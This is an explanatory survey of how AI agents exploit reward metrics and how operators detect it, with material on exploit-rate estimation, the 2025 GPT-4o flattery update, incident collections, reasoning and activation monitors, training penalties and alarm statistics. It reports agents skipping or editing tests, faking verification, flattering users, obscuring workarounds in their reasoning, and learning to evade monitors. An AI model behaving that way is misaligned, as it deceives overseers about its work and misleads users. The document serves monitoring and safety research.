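As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine metrics, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size. In the highway simulation, smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept it on the ramp, much like the self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment.

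Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on the choice of true reward. The larger networks protected the patient better, and Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment only because they assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin breaks even if it prevents one visit per 4,200 units or so. The larger networks used more than that per visit prevented, though many patients would gladly pay for the extra insulin.

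A positive correlation between the metric and the true reward was weak evidence that an agent was not exploiting the metric. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each trained agent. It was lower than it had been early in training but usually still strongly positive, even for agents that exploited the metric. The only negative correlation they found was in the case where the metric used average speed instead of commute time.

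These shifts occurred between separately trained networks of different sizes. An operator would face such a shift when replacing a deployed system's model with a more capable one. Trends across the smaller networks gave little warning, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep a system safe. The metric tended to rise quickly at the shift, so an operator watching for jumps might notice it, but only after the behaviour had changed.

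Pan and colleagues therefore set a detection task. The detector receives a trusted policy, usually a smaller network that people have checked, and has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. Their detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. One measure they used is the Hellinger distance, in their version

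H = ½ × Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action and the sum covers all actions. Take the support agent's policy for refund requests: 80% refund, 15% pass to a person, 5% close without doing anything. If a new model changes this to 50%, 5% and 45%, the distance is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in the opposite direction, from 45% empty closures to 5%, gives the same 0.13, so the detector registers that behaviour has changed but not whether it has become worse.

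The distance averaged over a run ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one 88.9% of the time in one traffic task but only 59.5% of the time in the epidemic task, where the range of distances within a run reached 88.1%. Every detector that Pan and colleagues reported fell below 60% on at least one task, when chance would give 50%, and an operator would not know in advance which detector to use. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies. One of the researchers labelled the policies, and the benchmark excluded the ambiguous ones.

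### Estimating exploits before they appear

Average scores cannot reveal an exploit that a model uses once in several thousand attempts. A search for rare exploits might therefore warn of a shift when the scores do not. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI estimated the probability of exploits while they were still rare, to try to predict which ones a model would learn.

The researchers used coding problems with deliberately flawed checking programs. One program, for example, skipped all its tests if the submitted code contained a certain phrase. Each problem included a hint about the flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed program but failed a secure one. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and saved versions along the way.

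To find rare exploits without generating millions of answers, they used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for this. They trained a copy of the model, the "donor", on solutions that contained exploits but no reasoning. They took the opening words of the donor's reasoning, had the original model continue from them, and counted the exploits. They weighted each exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write that opening and q is the probability that the donor would. Suppose a tenth of the openings lead to an exploit, and each of those openings is 100,000 times less likely from the original model than from the donor. The estimated exploit rate is then 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

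The method's early estimates of the exploit rate were far too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated about 1 exploit in 330 million attempts, while direct sampling found about 1 in 3,400. At the last checkpoint, it estimated an impossible rate of 110%, while the measured rate was 61%. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that a system is safe.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate for each type of exploit rose over the first two or three checkpoints, and used this to predict whether the model would eventually use that exploit more than 10% of the time. The predictions ranked all 6 cases that crossed 10% above all 10 that did not. Predictions made using openings written by an unrelated model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were no better than chance.

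EleutherAI calls the results inconclusive. Eight of the 10 negative cases came from training on unrelated data and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to recognise whether a model was learning to exploit at all. The researchers also used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning, and looked for types of exploit they already knew. A model learning from live rewards could find one nobody had listed. The method also requires fine-tuning a copy of the model and reading its token probabilities, which an operator who rents a model over the internet often can't do.

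The early exploits looked like accidents. After 15 training steps, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". After 44 steps, the share was 16.7%. The donor's openings steer the model towards deliberate exploitation, so they missed most of these early cases, which helps explain the low estimates. The earliest exploits may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary bad code. At a rate of 1 in 3,400, the support agent would falsely close a ticket this way every three or four days, and a reviewer who found one would reasonably take it for a mistake.

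There is some evidence that exploits leave early traces, but only for known exploits in an easy setting. This evidence does not extend to the sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' simulations, because those agents produced no written reasoning to sample from and nobody has run a comparable search on them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed most of OpenAI's pre-release checks. Each of its changes, including the reward for thumbs-up ratings, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in A/B tests with a small number of users.

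The main warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It chose to release an update with good metrics rather than hold it back because of a few subjective impressions.

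The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the next two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, about three days after the release finished, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of the events and said the decision to launch had been wrong.

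Measuring approval more precisely would not have helped the A/B tests catch the problem. Suppose 70% of a model's replies are helpful, and users give a thumbs-up to 80% of helpful replies and 40% of unhelpful ones. The overall approval rate is 68%. An update then teaches the model to flatter, which raises approval of unhelpful replies to 75%, while the share of helpful replies falls to 60%. Overall approval rises to 78%. A test with 1,000 ratings of each version would measure this ten-point rise to within about four points, and a test with a million would measure it to within about a tenth of a point, but both would favour the less helpful model.

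More ratings reduce random error, but the error here is systematic and affects both the reward and the test. A useful check needs different errors from the reward. Expert testers who read a conversation from outside aren't the ones being flattered, so they could notice something that the ratings didn't capture.

The stress test would probably not have helped much either. Reformatting a reply doesn't remove flattery, and the test alone caught only 11.7% of the replies that agreed with users to please them. The correlation tracker did far better on such replies, but it compared the judge's scores with those of people recruited to label the data. If an operator used the flattered users' approval instead, the correlation could stay high while the replies got worse.

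After the incident, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to testers' impressions. But those impressions are hard to use as a warning sign, because some testers will find something slightly off in almost any new model.

### User reports

People who use a system can notice behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, during the April weekend, and complaints about an overfamiliar model led it to discover the goblins. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a searchable website, contained 3,607 complaints about AI agents in 2026, collected from public sources such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the forum Hacker News.

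The project's organisers describe the entries as reports, "not verified events". A language model sorted them into fourteen categories, and the published figures include only reports it classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The confidence scores are the model's own estimates, so they don't show how often people would agree with the labels.

The headline number also covers much more than exploitation of a metric. Only 217 reports, or 6%, are labelled "reward hacking". Adding the reports labelled as faking a metric or tampering with tests brings the total to at most 349, since one report can have several labels. The largest category, with 1,566 reports, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than its user wanted. An accompanying forum post with the same title, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, nevertheless calls the whole collection examples of reward hacking.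 It argues that training taught agents that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a safeguard. That may be true of many cases, but a user's complaint rarely contains evidence of what training rewarded.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide. In 25 of them, the agent did both. A list this small is more useful for studying what agents do than for detecting a change in how often they do it.

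Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. If the number of reports doubles while use triples, the problem has become less common per task. News coverage can also prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored. The website rates 79% of its reports as involving no real damage or a recoverable loss, but people may not report small problems or may be unable to discuss serious ones in public.

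An operator knows the total number of interactions, which public collections lack. Suppose 1% of the customers whose tickets the support agent falsely closes write to complain. The agent's behaviour on day A would produce about 7 complaints a week and its behaviour on day B about 25, a clear difference. But if a news story doubled customers' willingness to complain, day A's behaviour would produce 14 a week without any change in the agent. Reading the complaints would help staff interpret such a rise, since each one names a ticket they can check. Complaints are much less useful for detecting flattery, because the users who are taken in by it are satisfied.

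## Monitors that read an agent's work, reasoning and internal states

Totals can show an operator that something has gone wrong, and a complaint can point to one case. To find the other cases, the operator needs a monitor, which is a person, program or model that scores individual runs for signs of exploitation. Monitors differ mainly in what they read.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates delivery dates. One test expects 1 March, but the function returns 29 February. The agent changes the test to expect 29 February, and all the tests now pass.

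The agent's files and actions show the edit. A program can compare the old test file with the new one, or restore the original test and run it again. But tests contain mistakes too, and if the delivery falls in a leap year, the agent may have been right to correct this one. The agent's written reasoning may show whether it changed the test because of the leap year or because the bug was hard to find and the test easy to change. The remaining evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token it reads or writes. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. A person can't read them, but a classifier can learn which patterns accompany cheating.

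### What written reasoning adds

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI was training the agent, a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, on programming tasks. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for tests that the agent had skipped or fooled. One version of the monitor saw only the agent's actions and final output, and another also saw the reasoning.

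During training, the agent discovered two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could count them and check which ones each monitor had caught.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
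| Both exploits together | 60% | 95% |
| Flagged runs that contained either exploit | 81% | 77% |

Out of 100 runs with one of these exploits, the monitor that didn't read the agent's reasoning missed 40, and the one that did missed 5. The last row understates the precision of both monitors, because it counts a run flagged for some other kind of cheating as an error.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor detect exploits because the reasoning is often part of how the agent arrives at them. An agent that has just written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests is more likely to skip them. In one run, the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result by making a verification function always return true.

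In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues gave a less advanced agent the ability to edit the tests but instructed it not to. They counted a run as cheating if its final code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning caught almost all of these runs. This was because the agent had become more open about what it was doing as it cheated more, not because the monitor had improved.

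The 95% applies to two exploits that the researchers already knew about. They came across few others that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched systematically. A monitor needs only enough information about the model's thinking to predict the behaviour in question. According to Baker and colleagues, it can fail to get this information either because the reasoning omits it or because the monitor doesn't understand the form in which it appears.

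### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, the company's new flagship model, gave monitors less usable information than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI tested both models with three monitors, one that read only the reasoning, one that read only the actions, and one that read everything. Each monitor answered a question about what the model had done, and OpenAI scored it on both the cases it caught and the innocent cases it cleared. Nobody had asked the models to hide anything in these tests.

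Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning. It also scored lower when the monitor read everything, as the monitors in OpenAI's products do. Most of the gap in the reasoning tests arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

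In a test called Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more explicitly called it a way around the constraint. Wording like Astra's leaves a monitor less certain, although OpenAI does not regard it as necessarily deliberate concealment. If the agent in the delivery example wrote only that it was updating a test, a monitor would learn little from its reasoning beyond what the file comparison shows.

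Astra scored higher than Sol with the monitor that read only actions. Some of this gain was real, because Astra's final answers in two of the tests were more open about what had influenced them. In Impossible Coding Tasks, however, the difference came from false alarms on Sol's runs. OpenAI expects that actions alone would reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour, because highly destructive actions are conspicuous. Actions are poor evidence of deliberately weak work, which looks much like an honest mistake.

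OpenAI nevertheless judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The drop in monitorability weakens this evidence, since monitors may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. A forum commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls some of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment unjustified and suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

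With the release, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It also warned that if later models show a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

### Probes and AUC

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

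s = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + b

where the h are the activations, the w are the weights and b is a constant. The probe can turn s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, s would be 1.5 and the probability of cheating 82%. To find the weights, researchers need many runs that someone has already labelled as honest or cheating.

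A simpler probe subtracts the average activations of honest runs from those of cheating runs, then measures how far a new run's activations lie along the resulting direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that such probes easily detect reward hacking, and also uses them to decide when to limit a model's activations as it runs (activation capping).

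Researchers usually measure a monitor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three cheating runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The cheating run has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score honest runs higher than cheating ones. The number of false alarms an operator will face also depends on the score that triggers an alarm and on how rare cheating is.

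### HackTrace

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors on 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve competition programming problems. The model had up to three turns per run, with feedback from the tests between turns. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite both its solution and the test file. In the other, the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only within the solution, for example by storing the expected answers.

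The researchers gave each run two labels. The behaviour label was positive if the final files showed any of four kinds of shortcut: tampering with tests, storing expected outputs, treating the visible test inputs as special cases, or bypassing the evaluation. The success label also required the shortcut to have worked, meaning the run passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the runs. A rule marked the rest as honest because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of about 107,000 earlier runs, and a person with help from a language model agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of 305 runs.

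The HackTrace monitor reads activations the agent already computed while writing its code, so it doesn't have to run the language model again. Its best single probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so a brief suspicious passage still counts in a long file. A combined version adds more probes and 22 features of the finished files. Jiang and colleagues tested the monitors on problems not used in training. They calculated the AUC separately for each problem before averaging, so a monitor couldn't score well just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on.

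| Monitor | Added time | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the changes to the tests | 0.4 ms | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| 22 features of tests and solution | 1.2 ms | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to act as judge | 36 ms | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| HackTrace, best single probe | 3.2 ms | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| HackTrace, combined | 8.4 ms | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

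When an agent edits a failing test, the files are slightly better evidence than the activations (0.991 against 0.981). The activations contribute more when the agent can't edit the tests, because features that describe changes to a test file are then useless. The combined monitor takes about a third of the time the model takes to write one token. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs, it caught 99% of the shortcuts. Two slower probes, which read the model's activations after it was asked whether it had responded truthfully, caught 91% to 93%.

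Some of the file-based monitors' accuracy comes from sharing evidence with the judge that labeled the runs. The judge had seen a structured comparison of the old and new tests, and the monitors used features from that comparison. A difference of a few thousandths between monitors also means little when two judges disagree on 4% of runs. Qwen3-8B wrote no long reasoning here, so HackTrace did not test the kind of monitor that Baker and colleagues used.

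### Training on attempts or on successes

The choice of label mattered more than the choice of monitor. On problems with editable tests, activation monitors trained on the behaviour label distinguished attempted shortcuts from honest runs with an AUC of 0.962 to 0.998. When trained only on successful exploits, they reached 0.133 to 0.650. An AUC of 0.133 means that, given one honest run and one attempted shortcut, the monitor rates the honest run as the likelier shortcut 87% of the time.

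One possible reason is that only 294 of the 11,003 training runs that took a shortcut with editable tests succeeded. A monitor trained on success is therefore taught to treat the other 97% as acceptable, like the honest runs. In the delivery example, if the agent changed the expected date but another test still failed, the run would be labelled acceptable even though the agent had taken the same shortcut.

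Monitors trained on success recognised successful exploits, with an AUC of 0.882 to 0.987. On the read-only problems, where many more shortcuts worked, the gap between training on success and training on behaviour was much smaller. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the success label an unreliable substitute for the behaviour label, but do not claim that it always fails. The reversal also appeared with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUC was 0.45 to 0.70 for training on success and 0.84 to 0.995 for training on behaviour.

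### Detection while the model is still writing

A monitor can read activations before the agent has finished, so it might stop a run early. HackTrace's best single probe had an AUC of 0.949 when 75% of the way through the final turn, compared with 0.987 at the end. The researchers worked out the 75% point afterwards, from completed turns, and did not record when each shortcut began, so the result doesn't show that an alarm would come before the edit.

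In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked signs of reward hacking token by token in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as features, only a few of which are active at once, and fitted simple classifiers to those features.

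The classifiers were trained only on these two extremes, but they also worked on model versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, their F1 scores on the mixtures were between 0.76 and 0.95. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) The timing of the signal depended on the model: in Llama it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, in Qwen it built up towards the end, and in Falcon it varied with the share of hacking examples. A rule such as "check the first 100 tokens" would therefore work for some models but not others.

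Wilhelm and colleagues labelled the training activations by which version of the model had produced them, so activations from a harmless reply by the hacking version were still labelled as hacking. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise a fine-tuned model, which is less useful to an operator who has one model and wants to know which of its runs to inspect.

### How far the results generalise

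HackTrace's main results come from one small model and four kinds of shortcut, and its prompts encouraged cheating. The model was instructed to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and, when the tests were read-only, was also told that storing the expected answers would count as success. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without this encouragement. With read-only tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of runs to 0.9% (37 out of 4,000). With editable tests, they stayed about as common as before, at 19.5%, so the opportunity to edit a test mattered more than permission to cheat.

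The monitors still worked without retraining, though less well. At the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest runs, the best single probe caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the honest runs. With editable tests, it caught 82% of shortcuts and flagged 3.0% of honest runs. These figures are more relevant to an ordinary product, where nobody tells the agent to cheat, but 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

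Larger models may behave differently, and a probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't simply carry over to another, so each new model would need its own labelled runs. The labels also cover only kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of. For example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a probe to detect invented facts and used it on a model that was learning to write biographies. The probe caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared once the model began to cheat.

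Researchers have tried to make probes less dependent on particular exploits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) records activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any exploit for the probe to detect. The probe instead looks for precursors, such as whether the model is predicting what the flawed reward will accept. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios* found that methods derived from coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. That is encouraging, but the finding is about changing a model's behaviour, not detecting exploits, and a monitor could still miss a new one.

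Access also limits which monitors a company can use. A company that rents a model over the internet usually gets only the actions and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, so it relies on the developer to monitor the full reasoning and the internal states.

### Monitors as training penalties

A developer can also subtract a monitor's score from the reward, so that training discourages whatever the monitor detects. Jiang and colleagues gave each attempt the reward

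R − λψ

where R is 1 if the attempt passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. As in DeepSeek's training, the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so a shortcut has to end up below an honest failure. Suppose the monitor scores a successful shortcut at 0.9 and an honest failure at 0. With λ = 0.5 the shortcut earns 0.55 and the failure 0, and training still favours the shortcut. With λ = 1 it earns 0.1, and with λ = 10 it earns −8.

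The results in one of their settings follow this pattern:

| Weight λ | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4 |

Across all the settings with a weight of 2 or 10, HackTrace reduced the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. The pass rate also fell. In the table, it dropped from about 45% of attempts without a penalty to about 28% with the strongest one, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would conclude that the penalty had made the model worse. Honest passes were not always correct. Only 16–17% of attempts with a penalty were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without one.

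Wong and colleagues had less success with their first attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it learned to cheat without encouragement, by replacing the function that runs its tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or padding a biography with invented facts. In the coding setting, they penalized any response that a probe or a language model judge flagged. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the model still ended up cheating in most runs.

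Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. They tested artificial monitors that were given the right answer but reported the wrong one at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Four language model judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to suppress cheating better.

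With the artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, honest attempts scored higher on average than cheating. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. Cheating therefore averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was falsely flagged 10% of the time, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. With these rewards, honesty scores higher only if the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time. If the problems were easier, honest attempts would succeed more often and a less accurate monitor would be enough.

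Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All ten runs learned to cheat when the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, but only six did when it could solve 49%, and they began about 70 steps later on average. Hard tasks also made hacks more likely in Hu and colleagues' chains of coding agents.

Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, but under the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs deteriorated until they produced hardly any correct solutions. For the other two settings, Wong and colleagues then made their monitors flag more readily, used a more capable judge, and discarded responses flagged by probes instead of penalising them. Combined with easier problems, these changes reduced wrong agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved judge fully suppressed the invented facts in biographies, but the improved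 probe reduced them by only 9 percentage points. No method eliminated cheating in every setting without reducing performance.

HackTrace probably did better because its monitor was trained on labelled runs of the same model on the same kind of task, and its penalty was up to ten times the reward for passing. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probes on other data and set penalties of at most twice the reward for a correct solution. When they trained a probe on cheating from their own coding runs, it suppressed cheating there too. A developer has such examples only after the model has begun to cheat and someone has recognised it.

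Training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade that monitor. Wong and colleagues found that three judges not used in the training also became less accurate. Once the monitor is used in training, it is no longer a held-out measure, so the developer needs a separate audit to tell whether fewer flags mean less exploitation.

Baker and colleagues recommend not strongly penalizing an agent's reasoning, so that it remains useful as evidence. The developer may then have to accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a drawback they call a "monitorability tax". A monitor can also block flagged outputs during deployment and have the agent try again, which leaves the model unchanged. In their test, however, an agent that had learned to openly cheat often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts, in which case someone else would have to do the task.

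## Setting the alarm: false alarms, missed cases and delay

A monitor gives each run a score, and the operator chooses the alarm threshold at which staff get an alert or the system stops. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more exploits or catches them later. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because exploits are usually much rarer in a product than in the data researchers use to test monitors.

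### Rare exploits and false alerts

Suppose a coding assistant completes a million runs, and one in 1,000 contains an exploit. Its monitor catches 95% of the exploits and wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. That gives 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of the alerts are real. In general, if a share π of runs contain an exploit, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the honest runs, then

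share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching every exploit would raise the figure only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also what limits the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer systems.

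*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a detector with a good test score can still raise mostly false alerts. One detector with an AUC of 0.879, its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. At one attack per 1,000 runs, only about one alert in 250 would be real. The choice of harmless runs mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones. Detectors would probably have the same problem with a coding assistant whose users often have good reasons to change tests.

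Precision measured on a test set can mislead even more. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failed runs, but warns that 87% of its test runs had failed. If only 1% of runs failed, a precision of 0.97 would drop to about 0.05.

A second, slower check can make the alerts usable. Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,940 flagged runs, recognises 90% of the real exploits and mistakes 5% of the other runs for exploits. This leaves about 855 real and 500 false alerts, so 63% of the remaining alerts are real. At five minutes a run, the review takes 912 hours, compared with 83,000 hours for reading every run. But overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%.

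The improvement also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor and accepts half of the false alerts, only 15% of the remaining alerts are real. A weak second check can also cause missed cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that detects when an agent gives in to a request to leak information. At strict thresholds, a check that read only the text missed most leaks, so requiring both to agree discarded leaks that the probe had caught.

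In the same paper, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per model call led to at least one flag in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. A 5% rate per call may be tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag halts the agent, the operator needs to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate per episode.

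Acting on every alert takes a lot of effort, and ignoring alerts makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. An operator can also track the number of alerts instead of judging each one. If exploits doubled from 1,000 in one million runs to 2,000 in the next million, alerts would rise by about 940. Chance typically changes the total by only about 100, so the rise would be noticeable even though most of the alerts were still false.

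### Adding up small excesses

A smaller rise may be hard to see on any single day but still show up over a week or two. Suppose the support agent falsely closes almost no tickets at first, and customers reopen 5% of its resolved tickets on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. It then starts falsely closing about 23 of the 800 tickets it resolves each day, which raises the average reopening rate by 1 point.

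The simplest rule raises an alarm when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations from the mean, here above 8% or below 2%. With the average now at 6%, the figure exceeds 8% on only 2.3% of days, so the alarm takes about 44 days on average. The rule tests each day separately, so a run of slightly high days doesn't trigger it.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses that run of days. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, derives it by repairing a cruder rule. The cruder rule adds up each day's deviation from the mean, z, in standard deviations. The sum climbs steadily once exploitation begins, but on ordinary days it also wanders further and further from zero. Subtracting an allowance k every day pulls the sum downwards unless the figures are persistently high. Resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative stops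 a long good period from hiding a later problem:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

The best allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. For normally distributed figures and a shift of δ standard deviations, the logarithm of how much likelier a day's figure is with the shift than without it equals δ(z − δ/2). A figure above the midpoint is therefore evidence of a shift, and one below it is evidence against. Here δ is 1, so k is 0.5, and each day counts by how far its reopening rate lies above 5.5%. With a limit of 5, nine invented days might look like this:

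| Day | Tickets reopened | Excess over 5.5% (points) | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.1% | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.2% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.2% | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 6.8% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 6.1% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 6.3% | 0.8 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No day comes near 8%, so the three-deviation rule does not trigger an alarm. The last zero was on day 2, so day 3 is the best estimate of when the change began, and staff can start reading transcripts from there.

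The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average figures for both rules when they are used to detect changes in either direction. The statistics software company SAS also tabulates figures for a CUSUM that detects only rises. The corresponding figure for the three-deviation rule can be calculated from the normal distribution.

| | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Three-deviation rule |
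|---|---|---|
| Days between false alarms, both directions | 465 | 370 |
| Days between false alarms, rises only | 931 | 741 |
| Days to detect a 1-point rise | 10.4 | 44 |

The CUSUM is better on both counts. An operator worried only about more reopenings can use the version that detects only rises, which halves the number of false alarms. Watching for falls is also useful, because a fall might mean that the agent has made its tickets harder to reopen.

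The daily rule detects large shifts slightly faster than the CUSUM. It detects a rise of three standard deviations in 2.0 days on average, against 2.6 for the CUSUM, and Bourazas notes that people often run both. The CUSUM takes 38 days to detect a rise of half a point. All these delays are counted from the day the reopenings arrive, so if customers typically wait three days before they complain, the operator learns of the exploitation another three days later.

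After a repair, the operator may want a more sensitive alarm in case the repair failed. If the problem is still there, starting the sum at 2.5 instead of 0 cuts the average delay from 10.4 to 6.4 days. The textbook's interval between false alarms, for an alarm that detects shifts in both directions, drops only from 465 to 430 days.

### When the run lengths are wrong

The figures in the table assume that days are independent, that the reopening rate is normally distributed, and that the operator knows its ordinary mean and standard deviation. With real tickets, all of these assumptions may be false.

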